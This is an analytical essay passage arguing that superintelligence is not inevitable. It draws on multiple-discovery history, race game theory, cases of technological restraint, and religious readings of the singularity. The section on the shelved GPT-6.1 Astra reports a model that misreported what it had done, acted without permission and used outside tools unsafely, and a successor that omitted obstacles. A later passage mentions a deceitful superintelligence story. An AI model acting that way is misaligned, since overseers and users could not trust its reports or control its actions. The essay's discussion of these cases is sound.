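The population formula went wrong because people changed how they lived. AI's growth curves also depend on choices, such as how much companies spend on chips, so anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable has to explain why people could not choose differently. *The inevitability fetish*, an essay on the politics of AI, points out that the word "inevitable" often combines three messages: you can't stop it, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build it as fast as you can. Only the first is about whether superintelligence will arrive, and the other two don't follow from it, just as the inevitability of death doesn't mean we should hasten it.

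### Possible, given enough time

The simplest argument for inevitability is that the human brain is unlikely to be the best thinking machine physics allows, because evolution produced it without foresight and with almost no ability to undo a bad design. If a better one is possible, people have the whole future to try to build it. If there were a 2 percent chance of someone building superintelligence in each year that it didn't yet exist, the chance that it existed would be 18 percent after ten years, 64 percent after fifty and 87 percent after a hundred, and would keep approaching certainty.

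That result holds only if the yearly chance stays constant. If it halved every decade, perhaps because restrictions became more firmly established, the total chance would never exceed about 33 percent. The yearly chance depends on what people keep trying to do, and no law of physics sets a minimum for it.

In *On Inevitability*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) objects that "inevitable" sets no time limit, and that almost anything will happen over the entire future of humanity, including human extinction. He suggests "n-inevitable" instead, where *n* is a number of years. Someone might then say that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, and other people could dispute those numbers. Without a number, people can easily move from a plausible claim about the distant future to the conclusion that we might as well build superintelligence now. Borretti compares this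 to reasoning that since I am going to die someday, I may as well die today.

A deadline makes the claim much harder to defend. For superintelligence to be 99 percent likely within ten years, the yearly chance would have to be about 37 percent. Even then it would not be inevitable in the sense that matters here. The probability could be that high simply because people are very likely to choose to build it, and they could still choose not to.

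### Several inventors at once

Several people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time, which suggests that it would have appeared around then without any one of them. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. For example, they suggested that railways and electric motors made the electric railway inevitable.

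The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a much longer version of the argument in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009). He cites a count of 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists in which 46 percent believed others had anticipated their work once or twice and 16 percent three times or more. Secrecy during the Second World War created something close to an experiment, because six teams in four countries worked largely cut off from one another. Each team derived the four-factor formula, which engineers need to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. If Kelly is right, a world without OpenAI would still have got something like ChatGPT, probably within a few years.

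Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. More basically, no such list can include inventions that nobody made. Kelly relies on work by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases and found that the number of people behind each discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when many people each have a small chance of success. But a Poisson distribution also gives the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. If each possible discovery has an average of one finder over some period, 26 percent will have two or more, 37 percent will have exactly one and 37 percent will have none. So the pattern Kelly treats as a sign of inevitability is compatible with people missing more than a third of what they could have found.

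In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. That attention depends on funding, careers and law. The argument for inevitability is therefore strong as long as thousands of well-paid people are trying to build more capable AI, but it gives no reason to think they will always keep trying. The similarity of methods across AI companies is also weak evidence of independent discovery because, as Borretti observes, the same small group of researchers keeps moving between them.

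Kelly limits his claim to the general idea of an invention. He thinks the electric light was inevitable but Edison's bamboo filament was not, and he accepts that such details can matter more than the idea. Only two of the six wartime teams used the four-factor formula in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. Countries can also differ widely in how much they use an invention. Switzerland has electrified almost its entire railway network, while the United States has electrified about 1 percent of its own. Before Europeans arrived, people in the Americas put wheels on toys, but archaeologists have found no carts from that period. Building superintelligence would probably take enormous data centres as well as ideas, so someone would have to decide to pay for them.

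### Economic value

AI that could do most human work would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and it seems reasonable to expect that someone will always want to fund it. In the best version of this argument, nobody has to decide to build superintelligence. A company releases a slightly better model, earns money from it and spends the money on the next one. Each step makes business sense even to people who would vote against the final product. AI companies have had plenty to sell while developing better models. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a study of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, finds that some were easier to give up because they needed long development with nothing profitable to sell on the way.

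Borretti replies that if people lose control of superintelligence, they will not receive the wealth it creates. But an investor who thinks the risk is small, or who plans to sell before it matters, still has a reason to fund its development. Borretti also argues that modern societies give up valuable things for safety all the time, and he gives nuclear power as an example. He exaggerates when he calls it effectively illegal everywhere (China is building dozens of reactors), but several rich countries have closed working plants or stopped building new ones.

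Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, gives more examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against group A strep from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think.

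The vaccine case supports her well, because regulators made a decision that held for decades. Penicillin is different because nobody decided against it, and once a team took it seriously, mass production followed within a few years. AI already has the money and attention that penicillin lacked in the 1930s. Her examples refute the idea that a valuable technology always arrives promptly, but they are weaker evidence that people can stop one after investors have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it.

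### Historical necessity and competition

Some people think that history has a direction, with superintelligence at its end. The best-known example is Kurzweil's view that the singularity is humanity's destiny. Borretti calls this a superstition and reasonably objects that the same trends could just as well lead to people uploading their minds or enhancing their bodies. A trend that fits several incompatible futures cannot make any one of them necessary. Anyone arguing from history needs to identify a mechanism that keeps pushing events in the same direction.

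Claims that AI is inevitable are usually traced to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable* (2026), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits treats such claims as the latest form of this view. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a fixed part of teenagers' lives until evidence of harm accumulated and American school districts began banning phones. The example is a fair answer to the claim that every school and office must adopt AI, but a weaker one to the claim that someone will build superintelligence, because the schools changed only how children used phones that already existed.

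The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a more limited determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that determinists and their critics can both be right because they work at different scales. A historian who studies one invention closely finds engineers, officials and customers making choices that could have gone another way, but the pattern looks much more regular over centuries and across many societies. Dafoe attributes this regularity to military and economic competition, which can drive change even if nobody wants the result. Societies that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to conquer or outlast those that do not, and the rest copy them to survive.

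Competition therefore makes determinism roughly true when rivalry is intense, the technology gives a large and obvious advantage, and the rivals cannot agree to do without it. One of Maas's cases is Japan, where the Tokugawa government restricted firearms for about 250 years, although historians dispute how complete the restrictions were. The government had defeated its rivals at home and faced little threat from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed with modern guns within a few decades.

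Dafoe's mechanism works slowly, so it gives little support to a claim that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. It also favours technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them, and a superintelligence that escaped its owner's control would not do that, though a government might discover this too late. The urgent question for AI is whether rivals who see the danger coming could coordinate to hold back.

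### The race as a game

Vinge's version of the competition argument was that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Whether that is true depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two rivals can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they take more risks and neither gains a lead. A side that holds back while the other races gets 0. The table shows one side's payoffs, with two possible values for racing alone.

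| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |

When a side that races alone gets 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who think nobody can stop the race usually have something like it in mind.

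When racing alone has a payoff of 3, a side that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds. Fisher and Severini suggest that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. In this version of the game, two sides that would both gain from mutual restraint will race if each is convinced that the other will.

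Verification, meaning that each side can check what the other is doing, can turn the first version into the second. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if nobody notices, but the rival has a two-thirds chance of detecting the race early enough to join in, which leaves both sides with 2. Secretly racing is then worth 3 on average, and the honest side gets an average of 1.33 instead of 0 when the other cheats. Each side then needs only 40 percent confidence in the other before restraint becomes the better choice. Real verification would be difficult. A large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily, but an outsider cannot tell from its electricity use whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

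Grace uses her own payoffs to show that beliefs about danger also change the game. Building AI costs 1, a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, and a catastrophe costs each side 10. With no risk of catastrophe, this is an ordinary arms race. If catastrophe is certain, she calls it a "suicide race", in which neither side has a reason to build just because the other is building. At a 50 percent risk, building alone has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 if nobody builds. If the other side is building, joining in gives −6 and holding back gives −10, so each side wants to do whatever the other does. Her payoffs imply that building is always the better choice when the risk is below 45 percent and never the better choice when it is above 90 percent.

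Those thresholds are high because a catastrophe in this game is no worse than losing the race, and Grace says the numbers are made up. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 100 instead of 10, mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of about 8 percent. Below that level neither side has reason to leave the race, while above it both could leave together. Grace notes that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, a range that includes the new threshold. Each side acts on its own estimate of the risk, so a side that puts it at 1 percent will build, which gives a more worried rival a reason to build too.

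Grace also tried a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and safety research partly benefits the other side. In one example, AI that has not been made safe has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts all its effort into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because the safety research takes the opponent halfway to full safety. She does not think the models are very good, but they show that "they are racing, so we must" is not a valid inference without some estimate of the stakes.

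### How many companies can race?

Borretti's main evidence against inevitability is that very few organisations can build the most advanced models. He counts two, OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars on slight improvements. Only the United States and China are in the race, he writes, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear weapon. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. His count should include Google at least, but three American companies and a few Chinese ones are still few enough for two governments to regulate.

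Restraint in the race game is harder to sustain with more players. Suppose each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, and a single defector ruins restraint for everybody. With one rival, the chance that no rival races is 90 percent. With three it is 73 percent, and with four it is 66 percent, just below the two-thirds chance needed to make restraint worthwhile when the payoff for racing alone was 3. An agreement among a handful of companies could therefore work where one among dozens would fail.

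The obvious challenge to Borretti is that AI is getting cheaper and easier to obtain. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Several companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, and which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

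These facts weaken Borretti's argument less than they might seem to. Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of using AI at a level it has already reached, while Borretti's argument concerns the cost of reaching a new one. Ergo also comes from one of the world's richest companies. It gives many more people access to strong AI, but not the means to build something stronger than anyone has built before.

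Restraint would be harder to maintain over a longer period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. At those rates, a training run that costs $100 billion today would cost about $1.1 billion in three years and $54 million in five, which hundreds of companies and many governments could afford. If superintelligence needed a run of that size, a small group could prevent it for a few years but probably not for twenty. But much of the improvement in algorithms comes from the leading companies. If restraint stopped that work too, better hardware alone would lower the cost to only about $13 billion in five years. Governments could also control the supply of advanced chips, which very few factories can make. Borretti's argument is therefore strong for the next few years, but the case for lasting restraint has to rest on more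 than the current number of companies.

### Technologies people have held back

Human cloning is probably the clearest case of successful restraint. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, showed that researchers could clone an adult mammal, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Many countries ban the practice, and Grace stresses that they reached similar positions without an explicit agreement. Restraint has also largely held for editing the genes of human embryos to produce children. A Chinese scientist did it in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Neither technology offers a quick advantage, however. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait more than twenty years for the clones to start work.

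Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they offer an immediate military advantage. Maas estimates that countries began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden and Switzerland were both once interested in building the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections and promises of protection from nuclear-armed allies helped limit the spread. This is a success, but superintelligence might require a stricter standard, because even nine builders would be too many if a single uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe.

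The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how an agreement can fail. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its research until tens of thousands of people were working on weapons, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no routine inspections, so a country that cheated had little chance of getting caught, and the Soviet Union could expect what the race game calls the full payoff for racing alone.

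Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has worked because they remember weapons and broken treaties but rarely hear about machines that nobody built. Later generations also tend to assume that such machines would never have worked. The United States never built Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also abandoned radiological "death dust" and Vietnam-era attempts to control the weather. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

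Some of these cases of abandoned technology will probably not withstand scrutiny. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s partly to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the poor range of early batteries is at least as good an explanation. Cost helped to end nuclear-powered aircraft. Other cases show how little one country's decision can achieve. A Soviet committee stopped work on OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, and the internet came from the United States instead. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", but such work continued elsewhere.

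The best reply to these examples is that no technology people have held back was as valuable as AI. Cloning babies isn't profitable, and a bigger bomb adds little to an arsenal that can already destroy any city. AI could raise output in almost every industry and strengthen armies. Maas accepts that AI is harder to hold back. No single institution controls it, public opposition has been weaker than it was for some abandoned technologies, and a ban would have to cover a fast-moving field with both civilian and military uses.

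Part of AI's value does not depend on superintelligence. Governments could forbid training systems above some level of ability and still allow hospitals, laboratories and software companies to use the AI that already exists. They would give up the additional benefits of a much more capable system, but they would also avoid the risk that nobody could control it. People disagree enormously about the size of both the benefits and the risk, and history cannot settle that disagreement. History does show that governments have given up technologies with real military or medical value, although none of those technologies already had more than a billion users. It also shows that secret cheating is most likely where nobody can check.

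### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Maxwell Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that it was also less honest about what it had and had not done. It sometimes continued without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release.

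OpenAI's decision is a counterexample to the strongest form of the economic argument. The company had already paid to develop a more capable model and had customers waiting, yet its own researchers' concerns were enough to stop the launch. Heads of AI companies had called for slower development that same month (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), but this decision withheld an actual product. The commercial sacrifice was limited, though, because an assistant that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI had other new ones to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the decision (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

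Zeff reported that the company would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), said that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from one unreliable model and gave OpenAI perhaps two months to improve its successor, but it did not limit what OpenAI could train next or how fast Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies could develop their own models.

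## Why does the story of a decisive endpoint appeal to people?

Vinge and Kurzweil were both more certain of the singularity than their arguments justified, and so were many of their readers. Part of the reason may be that the story appeals to people in ways that have little to do with evidence. It gives history a direction and an endpoint, replaces many causes with one, and offers something to be in awe of. In the story, believers live at the most important moment in history, and in some versions they need not die. The story could appeal to people for these reasons and still be true.

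### A shape for history

In the classic account of why people want endings, *The Sense of an Ending*, the literary critic Frank Kermode (1967) argued that people are born and die in the middle of a story, so they imagine a beginning and an end to make sense of the part they see. His smallest example is a clock, which makes the same sound over and over. People hear "tick-tock" and turn every second sound into an ending. He mentions experiments in which listeners could accurately reproduce the interval between a tick and its tock but had trouble with the interval between a tock and the next tick, even though it never varied. Kermode thought that religions that teach that the world will end do the same thing on a much larger scale, as do novels.

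On this account, the singularity turns the history of computing into a plot. In that plot, the transistor, the chess computer and the chatbot are steps towards superintelligence rather than just a series of inventions.

People seldom abandon a story of this kind when its predictions fail. Kermode lists years that people once chose for the end of the world, including 1000, 1033, 1260, 1420, 1588 and 1666. When the year 1000 passed, some believers decided that they should have counted from Christ's death instead of his birth, which moved the end to 1033. Something milder has happened with AI. When Good's ultraintelligent machine failed to arrive by 2000, later writers kept his argument and moved the date. Setting a new date can be reasonable, as it is when a bridge takes longer to build than planned, but it becomes suspicious when nobody will say what would count against the forecast.

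In the twelfth century, the Italian abbot Joachim of Fiore taught that an age of transition would come just before the last days. Kermode thought modern people had made this transition permanent, so that the end is always under way and never arrives. His observation fits 2026 particularly well, because Altman's singularity with no tipping point is a transition of this kind. Altman's description may be more accurate than the old one, and it also lets people feel they live in a decisive time without setting a date that could prove them wrong.

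Kermode's evidence comes mostly from poems, plays, novels and theology. It shows that Western culture is full of imagined endings, but it cannot show that a need for endings made any particular engineer believe in AGI. He also distinguished fictions, which people know are invented and can drop when they stop being useful, from myths, which people mistake for the truth. A detailed scenario of AI in 2030 can be a good fiction in his sense, as long as its readers remember that it is invented.

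### Awe

Large machines can fill people with awe, a feeling that the historian David Nye calls the technological sublime. Sousa's *Technology as a social collective experience of nation building* reviews the book in which Nye traced this feeling through American history, from railways and skyscrapers to the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Nye describes the sublime as repeated experiences of wonder, often tinged with terror, which Americans usually had in crowds. He draws partly on Kant's idea that someone who faces an enormous object feels weak at first, then recovers by realising that the mind can conceive of something larger still. People can also take pride in having built the object, if it is a bridge or a rocket. Superintelligence offers an extreme version of both the weakness and the pride, because it would dwarf every human mind and be the greatest thing humans had ever made.

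Awe at a new technology wears off. Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, recalls that in 1880 a single arc light in a shop window drew a crowd, while a few decades later nobody looked twice at an electric sign. He also cites interviews with early users of the telephone. People who had first seen one in the 1890s still spoke of it with something like awe, but people born only a few years later said it had been no big deal. Mosco also collected the promises made for one communication technology after another. At a New York banquet in 1868, a speaker declared that Samuel Morse's telegraph had "annihilated both space and time". Guglielmo Marconi saw radio as the only real hope of permanent world peace. Around 1970, a Washington think tank recommended cable television as a cure for urban riots.

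Mosco concludes that each wave of enthusiasm depends on forgetting the one before. He thinks a myth is a story that lifts people out of the banality of everyday life, not just a false statement, so disproving it seldom makes it go away. ChatGPT went from a marvel to ordinary office software in about three years, which may help explain why the excitement has moved on to superintelligence.

Mosco's examples are a poor guide to how much a technology will change people's lives. The telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television all transformed daily life, and Mosco himself notes that electricity was most powerful once people stopped noticing it. The failed promises were mostly about human nature, such as an end to war and misunderstanding. His history therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will make people wise or peaceful, but much less reason to doubt that it will do most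 of their work. Nye's history has a bias of its own. Sousa points out that he found little resistance to new technologies, although other historians have found plenty, and she attributes this to his choice of awe as a subject.

### One cause and one date

A single machine that changes everything on a single date is far easier to picture and remember than the uneven way new technologies usually spread. Thousands of firms, schools and governments adopt them at different speeds and for different reasons, which makes for a dull story with no main character.

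Psychologists have good evidence that people overrate neat causal stories. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a question to 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet adding the invasion as a cause made the break in relations seem more than three times as likely. The typical estimate was 0.47 percent with the invasion and 0.14 percent without it, as Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

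Stories about AI often have many steps. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance if the previous ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the whole scenario has only a 33 percent chance. A reader who finds each step plausible will probably think the whole scenario is more likely than that.

The arithmetic can also favour believers. If three independent routes to superintelligence each had a 33 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 70 percent. The appeal of a good story is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a particular scenario than to doubt the general outcome it describes.

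### Living at the turning point

People who think about the future tend to assume that their own time has a special relation to it. Kermode noticed this even in scholars who knew better. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, for example, studied crises as recurring events but still concluded that the greatest was in his own century. Mosco searched Harvard's library for books published between 1998 and October 2002 that announced the end of something. He found eight on the end of the world, six on the end of time and four on the end of history, as well as books on the ends of baseball, homework and sweatshops. He had no earlier period to compare them with, and the turn of the millennium must have increased the number of such books.

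The idea of a decisive endpoint is especially flattering to people who work on AI. If the endpoint is near, their jobs may matter more than anyone's ever have, and even an argument on an obscure mailing list in 2005 becomes historically important.

Kermode took his scepticism too far when he wrote that it would be childish to claim that nuclear bombs give people a more authentic feeling of crisis than armies in the sky gave their ancestors. He may be right about the feeling, but the bombs exist and the armies were imaginary. People can feel equally threatened in every century while the actual danger changes a great deal. Kermode did accept that technology was changing faster than ever before, and said there was "nothing fictive about that".

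People also have reasons other than vanity to think the present is unusual. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave one in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy kept growing at 2 percent a year, then in about 8,200 years it would be more than 10⁷⁰ times its present size, which is probably more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. The growth that people now consider normal can therefore last for only a small part of the time that humanity might exist. This implies that recent centuries are unusual, but not what comes next, which could be an explosion in growth, a long slowdown or a collapse.

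### Escaping death

Kermode believed that when people imagine the end of the world, they are really thinking about their own deaths. The singularity story connects the two more directly. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both expect people to escape death by uploading their minds, or copying them into machines. Kurzweil has also said he hopes to recreate his dead father from the papers and records his father left.

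If the hope of escaping death drove the forecasts, people would tend to predict a date just before they expect to die. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, suggested in the 1990s that her colleagues did this, predicting mind uploading at around their own seventieth birthdays. Kurzweil's forecasts fit this pattern only loosely. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 when he predicts human-level AI will arrive and 97 at the singularity.

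In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. They found no sign of this in 95 dated predictions. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That suggests a less dramatic bias, towards dates that are near enough to interest people but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

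The theory that fear of death makes people cling to their world views has also lost support. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues published a repeat of one of its best-known experiments, with more than 1,500 participants across many laboratories, and did not find the effect. Some people do hope that AI will save them from dying, and a few say so. It is much less clear whether this hope changes their predictions, and the hope cannot explain why others expect AI to kill everyone.

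### The religious reading

The promise of eternal life has led many critics to see the singularity as a religious idea in technical language. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed this reading in the most detail. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans into purified bodies fit to live there. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traces the same pattern through two books by Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The table adds the expectation that the change will come soon, which Geraci also found in both sets of texts.

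| Part of the pattern | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Evil forces make good people suffer. | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec calls death a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". | The problem is human weakness, and nobody is wicked. |
| An imminent break | God will soon defeat evil. | Machines will soon overtake people, because computing improves exponentially. | Anyone can measure the trend, and no power intervenes from outside. |
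| A new world | God sets up a kingdom free from evil. | Minds live in virtual worlds and turn "dumb" matter across the universe into intelligence. | There is no last judgment, with the righteous on one side and sinners on the other. |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies. | People upload their minds. In a virtual environment, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". | Uploading leaves the body behind, whereas God transforms it. |

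The closest parallel with religion is the resurrection of the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect future minds to simulate dead people accurately enough to bring them back. Forecasts about computing power don't require this, so its appearance in both men's work is the best evidence that they were doing more than extending trends.

The pattern fits other writers less well. Kevin Warwick, an engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and Geraci acknowledges that the AI researcher David Levy is vague about what will happen to human minds. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine contains no heaven. Geraci chose Moravec and Kurzweil as his main texts because they show the pattern clearly, so they are not evidence of how common it is among people who expect superintelligence.

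It is harder to show that religion caused these beliefs than that it resembles them. Geraci's main evidence is a comparison with Japan. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. Geraci thinks traditions that find the sacred in ordinary objects helped the Japanese welcome robots as companions, without any wish to escape the body. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and he says the comparison needs considerably more data. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. His explanation therefore works only in hindsight, which makes it weak evidence that religion caused these beliefs.

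In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble tried to document this inheritance. He began with John Scotus Eriugena, a ninth-century philosopher who taught that the practical arts could help people recover the perfection Adam had lost. Noble followed this hope through the monasteries, Joachim's disciples and Francis Bacon to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, also finds the roots of technological salvation in Christian theology. The history is persuasive for the early centuries, when the inventors themselves wrote about Adam and the millennium, but less so for AI, a field full of atheists. They may have absorbed a Christian idea without noticing, or they may simply not want to die, a wish found in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* long before Christianity.

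The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn was drawn to the story after losing her religious faith. She had grown up in an evangelical family and studied at a Bible college before she became absorbed in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Her *Guardian* essay *God in the Machine* (2017) recounts how she gradually realised that Kurzweil was offering her what she had given up: a purpose for history and a life after death. She also discovered that the word "transhuman" appeared in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change a person undergoes on the way to heaven.

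Her essay is good evidence about one reader, and a 2016 survey gives a hint about others. It covered users of LessWrong, an online forum where people worked out many of the early arguments about AI risk. About 84 percent had no religious views, but only about 30 percent came from families without any. Many had therefore left a religion, although the same may be true of educated young people with no interest in AI.

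LessWrong also produced the episode that most resembles religion. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward or punishment outweighs any earthly loss. Roko's idea adds a form of damnation, which Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts lack. But LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it, and most people who know the story find it ridiculous.

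Most of this literature interprets texts. Kermode and Noble rely almost entirely on this method, and Nye worked from newspapers, speeches, letters and diaries. Some studies use interviews. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci talked to roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. A cultural sociologist writing in the Social Science Research Council's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) did four months of fieldwork in Silicon Valley in the early 2000s and interviewed about 40 people in fields such as AI and virtual reality.

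Few studies have measured this appeal. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through a hobbyists' website, and found that 30 percent had read at least one book by Moravec, Kurzweil or a similar author. But readers do not necessarily believe what they read, and people who answer such surveys are probably keener than most. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec used to work, many people there told him they had never discussed these ideas before. There is strong evidence that popular books contain the religious pattern and some evidence that it attracts enthusiasts, but very little that it motivates the people who build the machines. None of these studies compares believers with otherwise similar nonbelievers, which would be needed to show that the appeal causes the belief.

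### Doom, salvation and conspiracy

Predictions that AI will destroy humanity have much the same form as predictions that it will save us. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides the apocalyptic story into six steps: a bad present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the frightening version, a deceitful superintelligence takes the place of the Antichrist and pretends to be good until it has enough power. The researchers who work out how to give AI human values become the saviours. In both versions, a single event decides everything and a small group of technical experts has the leading role, so someone can move between hope and dread without changing many other beliefs.

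A story of doom can appeal to people because even a terrible ending gives history a meaning and gives those who saw it coming an important job. Speaking to Broadband Breakfast for *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci described ancient apocalypses as promises of a new world that encouraged persecuted people. He thinks modern versions replace God with supposed laws of science. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, who trained as humanist clergy, finds both digital gods and threats of damnation in the technology industry.

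Thelot is wrong to treat the catastrophe in both the Christian and the AI story as inevitable and as a necessary step towards paradise. Most people who warn about superintelligence think that the disaster is avoidable and that nothing good would follow it. Their warnings are more like Jonah's than like those in Revelation. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city, but they change their ways and God spares them.

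In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025), Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy. He argues that both are flexible enough to survive when events do not go as planned, and that believers think they have seen a hidden truth that will lead to a better world. The comparison is fair for anyone who insists that AGI is close but will not say what it would be able to do, because no result could prove that person wrong.

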